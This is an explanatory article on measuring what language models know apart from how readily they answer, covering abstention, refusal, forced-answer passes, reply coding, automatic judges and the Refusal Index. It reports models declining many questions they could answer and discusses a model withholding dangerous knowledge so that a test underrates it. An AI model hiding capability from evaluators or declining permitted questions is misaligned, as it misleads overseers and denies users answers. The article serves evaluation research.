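# Separating what an AI model knows from how readily it answers

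## Why one test score mixes knowledge with readiness to answer

The usual way to measure what a language model (an AI system that produces text) knows is to ask it a fixed set of questions and calculate its accuracy, the share of all the questions that it answers correctly. Accuracy would be a fair measure of knowledge if the model answered every question, but many models don't. Sometimes a model replies that it does not know or that the question has no answer, which is called *abstention*. It may also decline a request as harmful or not allowed, which is called *refusal*. Either reply scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

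The score therefore depends on both what the model knows and how inclined it is to answer. This is one case of the wider distinction between capability and propensity. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally describe a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. One of the 28 propensities in their battery is ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer as if expert when one is not. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, add the condition that a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at the task when it tried. This condition matters for test scores because accuracy counts a skipped question as a failure, even though the model did not try to answer it.

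### Two models with the same score

Take two models, A and B, and give each the same 1,000 short-answer questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Skipped questions it gets right when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Model B | 400 | 100 | 500 | 100 |

Both models have an accuracy of 40%. The last column comes from a *forced pass*, a second run in which the evaluator tells the model to answer every question. If the answers already given do not change, A gets 410 questions right in all and B gets 500. A model's measured *knowledge* is the share of questions it gets right when it must answer every one, which is 41% for A and 50% for B. This figure can depend on the format of the questions, since a model choosing from four options will sometimes hit the right one by luck.

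Accuracy doesn't reflect B's nine-point lead over A in knowledge, or the fact that A gave five times as many wrong answers.

*Coverage*, the share of questions a model attempts, is 90% for A and 50% for B. It depends on knowledge as well as caution, because a model that knew all 1,000 answers would have little reason to skip any, however cautious it was. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize existing tests of propensities, which often confuse a tendency with a capability or a refusal mechanism when the test situations vary in difficulty. *Accuracy on attempted questions* (correct answers divided by attempted questions) is 44% for A and 80% for B. It also depends on both knowledge and caution, because a model can raise it by knowing more or by skipping more of the questions it would get wrong.

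*Readiness to answer*, which some evaluators call response propensity, itself has two parts. Look at what B skipped. Of the 500 questions B would have got wrong, it skipped 400; of the 500 it would have got right, it skipped 100. Now imagine a twin of B that knows exactly as much but picks its 500 skips at random. On average the twin would give 250 right answers and 250 wrong ones. Its knowledge and coverage match B's, yet its accuracy is 25%. What the twin lacks is *discrimination*: how well the decision to answer or decline separates the cases where the model is right from those where it is wrong. The other part is the *threshold*, the level of evidence or confidence at which a model switches from declining to answering. The threshold governs how many questions a model skips, and discrimination governs how well it chooses them. (Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions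 under uncertainty, calls them sensitivity, or d′, and the criterion, or c.)

The first pass alone cannot determine the three quantities without some further assumption. It yields three counts, but they must add up to 1,000, so only two are independent, and two numbers are not enough to solve for three unknowns. A forced pass supplies a third number by sorting the skipped questions into those the model would get right and those it would get wrong.

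### Retention, monitoring and control in human memory

The three-part split is older than language models. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) wanted to explain how people such as eyewitnesses stay accurate when they are free to leave things out. A witness who names three of the five people present at a scene, and nobody else, has recalled 60% of those present with 100% accuracy. If the witness adds a wrong fourth name, recall stays at 60% but accuracy drops to 75%.

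In their account, a person asked a question retrieves a best candidate answer and estimates the probability that it is correct. The person gives the answer only if that probability reaches a cut-off, which depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. Performance depends on retention (how many of the candidate answers are right), monitoring (how well the probabilities distinguish right candidates from wrong ones) and control (where the cut-off is, and whether the person sticks to it). For a language model, the counterparts are knowledge, discrimination and threshold.

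To observe all this, they had people take the same test twice. In their first experiment, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a test of 60 general-knowledge questions, with some writing in their own answers and others choosing among five options. In the first phase, the students had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. In the second phase, they took the same test but could skip questions. They earned one shekel for each right answer and lost either one shekel or ten for each wrong one. In language model evaluation, the counterpart to this announced payment scheme is the *open rubric*, a prompt that states how correct answers, errors and abstentions count.

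Students who wrote in their own answers got 46.7% right when they had to answer every question. When they could skip questions under the mild penalty, 76.4% of the answers they gave were right, but the share of all questions they got right fell to 38.0%. Under the harsh penalty, 88.1% of the answers they gave were right. Their decisions to answer or skip closely followed their confidence. Answers they later volunteered had an average confidence rating of 0.89 in the first phase, compared with 0.29 for answers they withheld, and a simple confidence cut-off reproduced 92% of their decisions. The estimated cut-off averaged 0.61 under the mild penalty and 0.84 under the harsh one.

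Only 1.1% of people's answers differed between the two phases, and the changes were as likely to be for the worse as for the better. The figures of 41% and 50% for models A and B depend on answers staying the same in this way. Language models commonly draw each answer at random from a range of likely ones, so an evaluator cannot assume that their answers will be as stable as people's.

The second experiment tested whether monitoring matters independently of knowledge. Thirty students took a test that mixed ordinary questions, very difficult ones, and "deceptive" ones, which many people confidently get wrong (for example, by naming Sydney as the capital of Australia). Because the deceptive questions were also harder than the ordinary ones, Koriat and Goldsmith combined 12 ordinary and 18 difficult questions into a comparison set. When students had to answer every question, they did about as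 badly on this set as on the deceptive one.

| Question set | Forced: right, of all questions | Free to skip: right, of all questions | Free to skip: right, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.9% | 22.3% | 75.0% |
| Deceptive | 11.8% | 7.6% | 21.0% |
| Matched to the deceptive set | 11.2% | 8.6% | 63.0% |

Retention is nearly equal in the last two rows, yet the answers the students chose to give were three times as likely to be right on the matched set. A difference in caution probably does not explain this, because the estimated cut-offs were close, at 0.68 for ordinary questions and 0.63 for deceptive ones. The students' monitoring failed on the deceptive questions, where their confidence barely predicted whether they were right.

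Koriat and Goldsmith thought that signal detection theory could not make this separation, because in its usual application to recognition memory a single index, d′, reflects both retention and monitoring. *No Special K!* (2007) responded with a "type-2" form of the theory, which compares the decision to answer with the correctness of the answer, and applied it to people taking the Scholastic Aptitude Test. The two positions are closer than that title suggests. Koriat and Goldsmith had already granted in a footnote that a type-2 d′ measures monitoring, but they argued that measuring retention requires a forced pass.

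The scheme can be applied to language models, but with some loss of detail. Koriat and Goldsmith had confidence ratings from their students, so they could distinguish a person who monitors poorly from one who monitors well but ignores the result. An evaluator who sees only whether a model answers or declines can't make that distinction, and discrimination as defined above combines the two cases. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the framework to the coarseness of answers, because someone unsure of a year can be cautious by naming the decade instead of skipping the question. A test that sorts every reply into right, wrong or abstained has no suitable category for such an answer.

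### What a low score can mean

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, adapted the choice between volunteering and withholding an answer to 20 language models. After each forced-choice answer, the model was prompted to keep or withdraw it. Across five tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal rate averaged 39 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked higher on accuracy, kept about 97% of its answers and withdrew right and wrong ones at almost the same rate. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, although on four of the tasks all of them were correct.

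R1's score on a sixth task mostly reflects how often it declined to answer. The model could decline a question before answering it and get a quarter of the credit. R1 declined 98.6% of the questions and scored 0.253. Any model that declined nearly everything would have scored about 0.25, however many answers it knew.

These results come from single runs, and Cacioli's sorting of models into confident, withdrawing and selective types depends heavily on the cut-offs. Moving them by five percentage points reclassifies about half of the models. The tasks where R1 got every answer right can't be used to measure how well it tells its right answers from its wrong ones, because it gave no wrong ones. They do show that a model can have the right answer and withhold it almost every time.

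Mixing knowledge with readiness to answer becomes a safety problem when the questions concern dangerous subjects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody to develop a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. On a test of that knowledge, it could score as low as a model that knows nothing about the subject. If the model lacks the knowledge, the developer has little to guard against in that area and mainly needs to test again as models improve. If the model is withholding the knowledge, its refusal is the safeguard, and the developer needs to learn whether that refusal survives cleverly worded requests or further training meant to remove it. A developer who mistakes withholding for ignorance may release a model with far too little protection. The opposite mistake is less dangerous, but it leads to needless restrictions on a model that lacks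 the knowledge.

### The invariance check

To test an estimate of a model's knowledge or discrimination, an evaluator can change only the model's readiness to answer and see whether the estimate stays the same. Any method that claims to separate these quantities has to pass this *invariance check*. Evaluators need this indirect test because they can't look up a model's true knowledge and compare the estimate with it.

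Suppose a new instruction makes model B more willing to answer without changing what it knows. It now skips 250 questions, and gets 480 right and 270 wrong. Accuracy rises from 40% to 48%, while accuracy on attempted questions falls from 80% to 64%. A forced pass over the 250 skipped questions adds 20 right answers, for a total of 500, so the estimate of knowledge is still 50%. Of the three measures, only the forced-pass estimate passes the check.

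Instructions can change how readily a model answers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave twelve models system prompts (standing instructions given before the questions) that ranged in steps from extreme reserve to extreme overreach. They then estimated each model's tendency to answer beyond its knowledge from its choices on a test built for this purpose. The correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.89 for eleven of the twelve models. It was lower for OpenAI's o1 because one estimate failed.

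Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, made invariance an explicit requirement and tested it on real models. (They call abstention "refusal".) Their measure, the Refusal Index, is a rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question and its probability of getting it wrong, so it estimates discrimination. They ran five models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, under prompts that ranged from bold to cautious. Between the runs with the fewest and the most abstentions, accuracy fell by an average of 0.80 on a normalized scale, and accuracy on attempted questions rose by 0.49. The Refusal Index changed by 0.07, but this average somewhat understates how much it moved, because rises in some models cancel falls in others. Ignoring the direction of change, the mean shift is about 0.18, and the shift for Gemma-3-12B was 0.42.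 The index is much closer to invariant than accuracy is, but it is not stable for every model.

The check assumes that the prompt changes only the model's readiness to answer. But a prompt that urges caution may also lead a model to reason for longer before it replies, so a shift in the estimate could reflect a real change in what the model gets right. An estimate can also pass the check without measuring anything of interest. For example, the number of letters in a model's name stays the same under any prompt. A useful estimate must also change when the thing it is meant to measure changes. Testing this requires something like Koriat and Goldsmith's deceptive questions, which impaired monitoring while the forced score stayed level with that of the matched set.

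## Deciding what counts as an answer, an abstention or a refusal

The figures for models A and B came from replies already sorted into right, wrong and abstained. Real replies are free text, so an evaluator first needs a rule for categorizing each one and a person or program to apply it. Coverage, accuracy on attempted questions and every estimate built from them depend on this step, which researchers call coding.

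### The three-way grade and what it merges

Tests with short factual answers usually have three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. SimpleQA's grading instructions use this scheme, and in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) applied a version of them to open language models (ones that anyone can download and run). A separate language model reads the question, the accepted answers and the reply, then picks a grade. Moon counts every "not attempted" as an abstention.

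That grade covers very different replies. "I don't know" suggests that the model lacks the answer. "This question has no answer" can be the best possible reply, and giving it may require knowledge. "I won't help with that" is a refusal, which doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Other replies ask for missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, which nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight.

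Hedged answers are the hardest to classify. "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1912" gives an answer but also expresses doubt. A grader that looks for an answer will mark it correct or incorrect, while one that looks for doubt may mark it as not attempted.

Some replies are counted as abstentions by accident. Moon gave 100 questions to OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before its final answer), and counted a reply as an abstention if the model hit the length limit before it finished thinking. With no instruction about abstaining, the model's abstention rate was 21%. Unfinished replies, which are not evidence of caution, made up 18 of those 21 percentage points.

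### A coding scheme that allows mixed replies

In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) have a language model judge whether each reply expresses uncertainty or treats the question as unanswerable and, separately, whether it gives a concrete answer, so a reply can do both. The judge also picks a reason for each abstention, such as insufficient information, uncertainty or a false premise. A garbled reply does not count as an abstention just because it contains words typical of one.

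Adding a third yes-or-no item, for refusal, gives a scheme that covers all the cases above:

| Reply | Gives an answer | Abstains, at least in part | Refuses, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1912." | Yes | No | No |
| "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1912." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I don't know." | No | Yes | No |
| "Leopards don't have wings." (to a question about how fast winged leopards fly) | No | Yes | No |
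| "How much does your dog weigh?" | No | Yes | No |
| "I can't help with that, because it could hurt someone." | No | No | Yes |
| "I won't give exact amounts, but the general method is..." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I have no information on this, and discussing it would be unethical." | No | Yes | Yes |

The evaluator grades correctness whenever a reply gives an answer. On a question with a false premise, a reply that corrects the premise should count as a success. Unfinished and garbled replies need their own code. A bare "I can't help with that" also needs its own code, because it doesn't include a reason that the coder could record.

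To calculate coverage, the evaluator still has to decide how to classify the mixed replies. Suppose 80 of model B's 500 abstentions were really hedged answers, of which 30 were right and 50 wrong.

| Model B | Hedged answers count as abstentions | Hedged answers count as attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 430 |
| Wrong | 100 | 150 |
| Abstained | 500 | 420 |
| Coverage | 50% | 58% |
| Accuracy | 40% | 43% |
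| Accuracy on attempted questions | 80% | 74% |
| Knowledge, after a forced pass | 50% | 50% |

The replies are identical in both columns. Knowledge stays at 50% as long as the model repeats its answers in the forced pass, because the 30 right answers count toward the total either way. An evaluator measuring knowledge can reasonably count hedged answers as attempts, since they contain something a grader can check. If the evaluator also reports the number of hedged answers, readers can undo that choice.

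The codes for abstention and refusal record the reason stated in a reply, which may not be why the model declined. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put 346 harmful questions to five open models, with and without documents from Wikipedia. Phi-4 declined one question on safety grounds when it had no documents. When given documents on gardening and plant management, it replied that they did not contain the information. The prompt restricted Phi-4 to the documents, so the second reply is no evidence of what it knows and is not good evidence of a safeguard. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that evaluators should distinguish such replies from a real unwillingness to help.

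Their own labels (safety, insufficient information and other) allow only one reason per refusal. Gemma 3 replied to one question that the documents contained nothing relevant and that the topic went against ethical and legal guidelines. That reply was labelled "other".

Lim and colleagues compared models' internal activity during abstention and refusal and found that the two patterns overlap only partly, which also supports coding the behaviours separately. The behaviours are still linked, so a change that affects one can affect the other, which is a reason to code both even in a study of just one. For example, a developer who makes a model less inclined to abstain might also make it less inclined to refuse harmful requests, and a single "declined" category could hide that. The models studied were fairly small, at 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the link may be stronger or weaker in larger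 ones.

### AbstentionBench and the reliability of automatic judges

Human coding is slow, so large tests usually rely on a language model as the judge. AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. A question may be unanswerable because it has no known answer, rests on a false premise, depends on recent events, is a matter of opinion, lacks necessary context or leaves the user's intention unclear. Kirichenko and colleagues created some of the questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

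They define abstention broadly, to include corrected premises, clarifying questions, replies that set out several viewpoints, and approximate answers with a warning that they may be out of date. Many hedged answers therefore count as abstentions, the opposite of the choice suggested above for measuring knowledge. This broad definition suits a test of whether models notice that a question has no direct answer.

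The main finding concerns reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built on:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |

The reasoning versions were more accurate, but when they should have abstained, they did so less often, by an average of 24 percentage points. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result may not carry over to current ones. Even then, at least one reasoning model abstained often. OpenAI's o1 did so on 66% of the unanswerable questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

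The rate also depends on which text the judge reads. By default, the judge used by Kirichenko and colleagues read only the final answer. When they added the model's written-out thinking, the judge found more expressions of uncertainty, but its labels became less precise. The models often expressed doubt while thinking and then gave a definite answer.

The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and it agreed with human labels on 88% of replies. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 replies and used 150 to develop the judge and 150 to test it, so the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The judge caught 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of its abstention labels were right. GPT-4o had almost the same overall agreement (89%), but it caught fewer of the abstentions (77%) and more of its abstention labels were right (96%). Reporting only overall agreement leaves out this difference.

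The judge's prompt includes the dataset's own label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label can be noisy. This is still a concern, because a judge that relied on the label would tend to count responses as abstentions where abstaining was correct.

Ordinary judging errors probably don't explain the gap between reasoning models and the others. The published figures imply that the judge mislabels about 9% of non-abstaining replies as abstentions. If a model truly abstains on a share *a* of the questions, the expected measured rate is

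0.83*a* + 0.09(1 − *a*) = 0.09 + 0.74*a*.

A true gap of 32 percentage points would then be measured as about 24. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on both kinds of model, it understates the difference between them. It is unclear whether the rates are the same, because the human-labelled replies came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. The 9% is also rough, because Kirichenko and colleagues chose the labelled replies to include both correct and mistaken judgements instead of drawing them at random.

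Other automatic judges have similar or better records:

| Study | What the judge decided | Replies labelled by people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Abstained or not | 150 | 88% |
| Lim and colleagues | Abstained or not | 200 | 89% |
| Lim and colleagues | Refused or not | 200 | 95% |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Reason for refusing | 100 | 84–85% |
| Moon | Correct, incorrect or not attempted | 240 | 97% |

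The tasks differ in difficulty, so the percentages are not a ranking. Moon's questions had short factual answers, which probably left less room for interpretation. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's study, the two human coders agreed with each other on 92% of replies, so even people found some cases ambiguous. When they disagreed with the judge, they almost always thought the model had not refused at all. In a typical case, the model apologized for lacking information and then gave an informative answer.

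### How the coding rule changes the results

Moon coded the same replies in two ways. The language-model grader judged from the whole reply whether the model had attempted an answer. A simple program counted an abstention only if the first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know", "not sure" or "unable to answer". Abstentions that only the grader found are "undeclared", because their first sentence contains no such phrase.

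For RL-Zero General, a reasoning model from the OLMo 3 family, the grader counted 20% of 200 replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%. Moon did not resolve the difference. It may be partly because this model never marks where its thinking ends, so the grader and the program both received the whole transcript, and a model is unlikely to state its final decision in the first sentence of its thinking.

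Other models have the same problem. In the main experiment, Moon told 12 model versions, from three training stages of each of four model families, to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right. On average, 12.7% of replies were declared abstentions and another 7.7% were undeclared. In three of the four families, nearly every abstention was undeclared, so the program found almost none of them.

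Even when the totals are close, the two methods may count different replies. For the released version of OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the grader counted 702 abstentions in 1,000 replies and the program counted 623. Both counted 559 of the same replies as abstentions, while the grader alone counted another 143 and the program alone another 64. Moon gave one point for a right answer, zero for an abstention and minus three for a wrong answer. The average score was −0.23 with the grader's coding and −0.54 in a version based on the program's. The difference in coding accounts for 0.27 of that 0.31-point gap.

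Coding can also change conclusions about discrimination. Moon asked each model, before it answered, whether it knew the answer, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as a self-assessment. This allows a comparison between the questions a model skipped and an equal number with the lowest self-assessments. On the four model versions where both codings allowed this comparison, the share of questions the model could have answered correctly was higher among its own skips, by only 0.2 percentage points with the grader's coding but by 17 points with the program's. An evaluator using the grader would conclude that the models chose their skips about as well as their self-assessments would have, while one using the program would conclude that they chose much worse. The program also graded correctness differently, so the coding of abstentions may not explain the whole shift.

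A strict reply format removes most of the ambiguity. When Moon told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the grader and the program disagreed about abstention on 0.4% of replies. However, the same instruction raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, so it also changes the behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure.

### Checking the coding

An evaluator should have people label a random sample of replies without knowing which model wrote them or what the automatic judge decided. The sample should be random because a set of difficult cases can't give the overall error rate. Moon's grader matched the human labels on 97% of 240 random replies, but on only 87% of 60 replies where it disagreed with the program. Those 60 replies still helped show which method to trust, because the program matched the human labels on just 10% of them.

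The sample also needs enough replies from each model, because a grader with high average agreement can still make more mistakes on one model than another, which can distort a comparison between them. Moon's random sample had 20 replies per model version, which is enough for an average over all 12 versions but too few to show whether the grader grades one version more strictly than another.

Moon recommends repeating the key comparisons with a second coding method that has closely matched human labels. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, met that standard, matching the human labels on 95% of the random replies, compared with 84% for the program. Agreement between two language models is not enough by itself, because they may make the same mistakes.

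Finally, the evaluator should publish the coding rule along with the results. The published rule should include the judge's full prompt and state whether the judge saw the model's thinking or only its final answer, and how hedged answers, unfinished replies and refusals are treated. If the raw replies are public too, other researchers can apply a different rule without running the models again.

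## Asking skipped questions again with abstention ruled out

After coding the replies, an evaluator knows which questions a model declined. The forced pass then shows how many of those the model would have got right.

### Running the forced pass

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the whole test with abstention allowed, and code each reply as right, wrong or abstained.
2. Put each question that the model declined to it again, in a fresh conversation. Keep the prompt the same except for the instruction about abstaining.
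3. Grade the new answers in the same way as the old ones.
4. Sort all the questions by whether the model declined them at first and whether its answer was wrong, using the forced answer wherever the model gave no other.

The new instruction has to be blunt. Moon used "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure," and added that an abstention would count as incorrect. Pan and colleagues told models to always give an answer and put ten sample questions in the prompt, each with an answer.

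Some models decline again anyway. Pan and colleagues count these replies as wrong, which matters little if they are rare. Suppose, though, that model B declined 50 of its 500 skipped questions a second time and got 90 of the other 450 right. Counting the 50 as wrong puts its knowledge at 49%, but the true figure could be as high as 54%, so an evaluator should report both limits. (Refusals on safety grounds are more likely to survive the new instruction, which makes the forced pass harder to use on hazardous topics.)

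For the two models in the running example, the forced pass gives these tables:

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, declined at first | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Model A, answered at first | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| Model B, declined at first | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Model B, answered at first | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Adding up the "right" column gives each model's knowledge, 41% for A and 50% for B. Comparing a model's two rows gives a rough idea of its discrimination. For example, B got 80% right on the questions it chose to answer and 20% on those it was forced to answer.

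Real models can show this gap. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes two small models trained to answer questions from retrieved documents, or to abstain if the documents were not good enough. Across seven sets of questions, the answers they chose to give were right 48% and 54% of the time on average. When forced to answer the questions they had declined, they were right only 13% and 11% of the time. These figures partly reflect the quality of the search, as well as what the models had memorized.

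Other models decline many questions that they could have answered. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked five models 1,800 four-option questions about financial facts that became public between January and September 2026. They asked each question three times with an "I don't know" option and three times without one.

| Model | Right when forced | Right when free to abstain | Abstained | Right among skipped questions (implied) |
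|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 3.5% | 96.4% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 9.5% | 87.4% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 18.9% | 63.7% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 10.8% | 84.6% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 9.8% | 82.9% | 31% |

The last column is calculated from the other three, assuming that the answers a model gave freely would stay the same when forced. Blind guessing among four options would get 25%. Terra, Luna and DeepSeek did only a little better than that on the questions they had skipped, while Astra got about half of its skipped questions right. Astra has the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest accuracy in the forced pass. When it was allowed to abstain, it gave an answer in fewer than 4% of its replies, and 98.4% of those answers were correct.

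### The Refusal Index

The two-by-two table also contains enough information to estimate discrimination, and the Refusal Index of Pan and colleagues is one way to do it.

The Refusal Index is the Spearman rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model declines a question and the probability that it answers wrongly when forced to answer. Each probability is the share of runs in which that happens when the same question is asked many times. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Because only the rankings matter, a prompt that makes the model more cautious about every question without changing their order does not change the index.

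Measuring all those probabilities would take a great many runs, so Pan and colleagues instead estimate the index from the two-by-two table, using a hidden-threshold model. In this model, each question has two unobserved scores, one for how strongly it inclines the language model to decline and one for how prone the language model is to error on it. The language model declines when the first score is above a cut-off, and gets the answer wrong when the second is above another cut-off. Across questions, the two scores follow a two-dimensional normal distribution (a bell curve extended to two quantities) with correlation ρ. An estimate of ρ from a two-by-two table is called a tetrachoric correlation.

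To locate the cut-offs, the evaluator needs the *inverse normal function*. The normal function, Φ(*z*), gives the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below the point *z*. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, works the other way round: it takes a share and returns the point with that share of the curve below it. Half of the curve lies below 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, and nine tenths of it lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. If a model declines a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *μ* wrong when it must answer them all, the cut-offs are

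Φ⁻¹(1 − *r*) for declining, and Φ⁻¹(1 − *μ*) for error.

Once the cut-offs are in place, each value of ρ implies a definite share of questions that are both declined and wrong. The other three shares follow by subtraction, because the row and column totals are already known. A computer then searches for the ρ that makes the four observed counts most likely. The last step converts ρ to a rank correlation:

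Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

This conversion is a minor adjustment, which never changes the value by as much as 0.02.

The index for model B can be calculated by hand. B declines half of the questions and gets half of all questions wrong when forced to answer, so both cut-offs are 0. In that case, the share of questions that are both declined and wrong equals 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π. For B this share is 400 out of 1,000, or 0.40. Therefore arcsin(ρ) = 2π × 0.15 = 0.942, and ρ = 0.809. The index is (6/π) × arcsin(0.4045) = 0.795, or about 0.80.

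Model A's ρ has to be calculated by computer. A declines 10% of the questions and gets 59% wrong when forced to answer, so the cut-offs are Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.41) = −0.23. If A's abstentions were unrelated to its errors, about 59 questions would be both declined and wrong. The actual count is 90, which requires a ρ of about 0.51 and gives an index of about 0.50. B therefore has better discrimination than A, as well as more knowledge. B's twin, which knows as much as B but skips questions at random, would have 250 questions in every cell and an index of 0.

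The bolder version of B tests whether the index stays the same when a model answers more readily. This version skipped 250 questions and would have got 230 of them wrong. Its index is 0.77, close to the original B's 0.80. The two would have matched exactly if it would have got 233 of the skipped questions wrong. The index also depends slightly on how the evaluator codes hedged answers. Counting the original B's 80 hedged answers as attempts instead of abstentions also lowers its index to 0.77.

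### Evidence on real models

Pan and colleagues applied the index to 16 models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, and five datasets. One dataset was SimpleQA, and another had 2,000 questions based on Wikipedia. The other three paired each question with a text that lacked the answer, contradicted itself or stated something false.

The invariance check on five of the models used four first-pass prompts, which varied in how strongly they urged caution and in how many of their ten sample questions ended in "unanswered" (none, one, four or six). The forced-pass prompt stayed the same.

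The index changed by about 0.18 on the normalized scale, ignoring direction, far less than the 0.49 change in accuracy on attempted questions. The F-score, which combines accuracy on attempted questions with plain accuracy, fell by 0.54.

Pan and colleagues also calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation over all four prompts divided by the mean. Rises in some models can't cancel falls in others on this measure. The coefficient averaged 0.09 for the index, 0.19 for accuracy on attempted questions and 0.22 for the F-score. They describe the index as roughly 70% less variable than the alternatives. That matches an average over all five alternatives, including the abstention rate, which the prompts were meant to change. The index varied about half as much as accuracy on attempted questions.

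Pan and colleagues also compared the index with a measurement that takes more computation. They asked each question 100 times, counted how often the model declined, and calculated how well that frequency separated right answers from wrong ones. Across models, the result had a correlation of 0.85 with the index, higher than with any other measure they tried.

Two models can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and on the index. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 34% of all questions right and Claude Sonnet 4 got 9%, but Sonnet 4's index was 0.52 and GPT-4.1's was 0.28. Sonnet 4 probably had lower accuracy mainly because it declined 85% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 declined only 6%.

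Despite the stability figures, the index ranks models less consistently across test settings than plain accuracy does. Over eight settings, agreement between the index's rankings was 0.47, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.87 for accuracy. The index had the highest agreement only after Pan and colleagues statistically removed the effects of accuracy and abstention rate from every measure. It then scored 0.49, and no other measure scored above 0.39. That adjustment makes sense for a measure meant to capture something separate from both. Still, an evaluator who ranks models by the index on one dataset shouldn't expect the same order on the next.

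The index also needs about 25% more questions than accuracy on attempted questions does to reach the same relative precision. At least one published value looks wrong, because Gemma-3-12B's index of 0.25 lies outside its 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

The hidden-threshold model has three adjustable numbers (the two cut-offs and ρ), and a two-by-two table with a fixed total has three independent counts. So the model can reproduce any table without empty cells exactly, whether or not the hidden scores follow a normal distribution. Pan and colleagues report that the normal distribution fitted better on average than three alternatives, but this is therefore weak support for it. The invariance check is more informative because it tests whether a single ρ can account for the tables from all four prompts.

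The other problem is that the index is defined in terms of probabilities, while the table records only one decision and one answer for each question. Suppose a model's chance of declining ranges evenly from 40% to 60% across questions, and its chance of error on each question equals its chance of declining it. The two rankings match perfectly, so the index is 1 by definition. But in any single run, the model's decisions and errors would be close to coin tosses, and the estimate from the table would be about 0.02. Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, and the correlation of 0.85 suggests that the noise doesn't much disturb comparisons between them, though it could still make all the estimates too low.

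### Lucky guesses and changed answers

A forced answer can be right by luck. Suppose each question model B skipped had offered four options. Blind guessing would give B the right answer to about 100 of the 400 questions it would otherwise have got wrong. B's measured knowledge would rise from 50% to 60%, and its index would fall from 0.80 to about 0.59, although B knows no more than before and skips the same questions. Luck matters less, but still matters, when the model has to write its own answer. For example, a question about a year has only ten plausible answers if the decade is known.

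Answers can also change for reasons unrelated to abstention. In Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment, people rarely changed their answers. For language models, Pan and colleagues compared pairs of first-pass prompts on the questions that a model answered under both, and the two answers got the same grade more than 90% of the time. Much of this agreement could be chance, because many of the models got most SimpleQA questions wrong, and two unrelated sets of answers that are each right 10% of the time would get the same grade on 82% of questions. The comparison also leaves out the questions a model skipped, which are the only ones the forced pass asks again.

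An evaluator can check for drift by including a random sample of the answered questions in the forced pass. If many of those answers switch between right and wrong, some of the model's apparent knowledge on the skipped questions may also be noise. Li and colleagues repeated the whole test, which requires asking more questions but produces a forced score that doesn't mix answers from two prompts.

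The largest known changes come from letting the model reason before it answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 20.6% of the questions in a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA without reasoning and 27.9% with it. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates, its score rose from 45.7% to 56.9%. Few of these questions need working out, so reasoning seems mostly to help the model recall facts.

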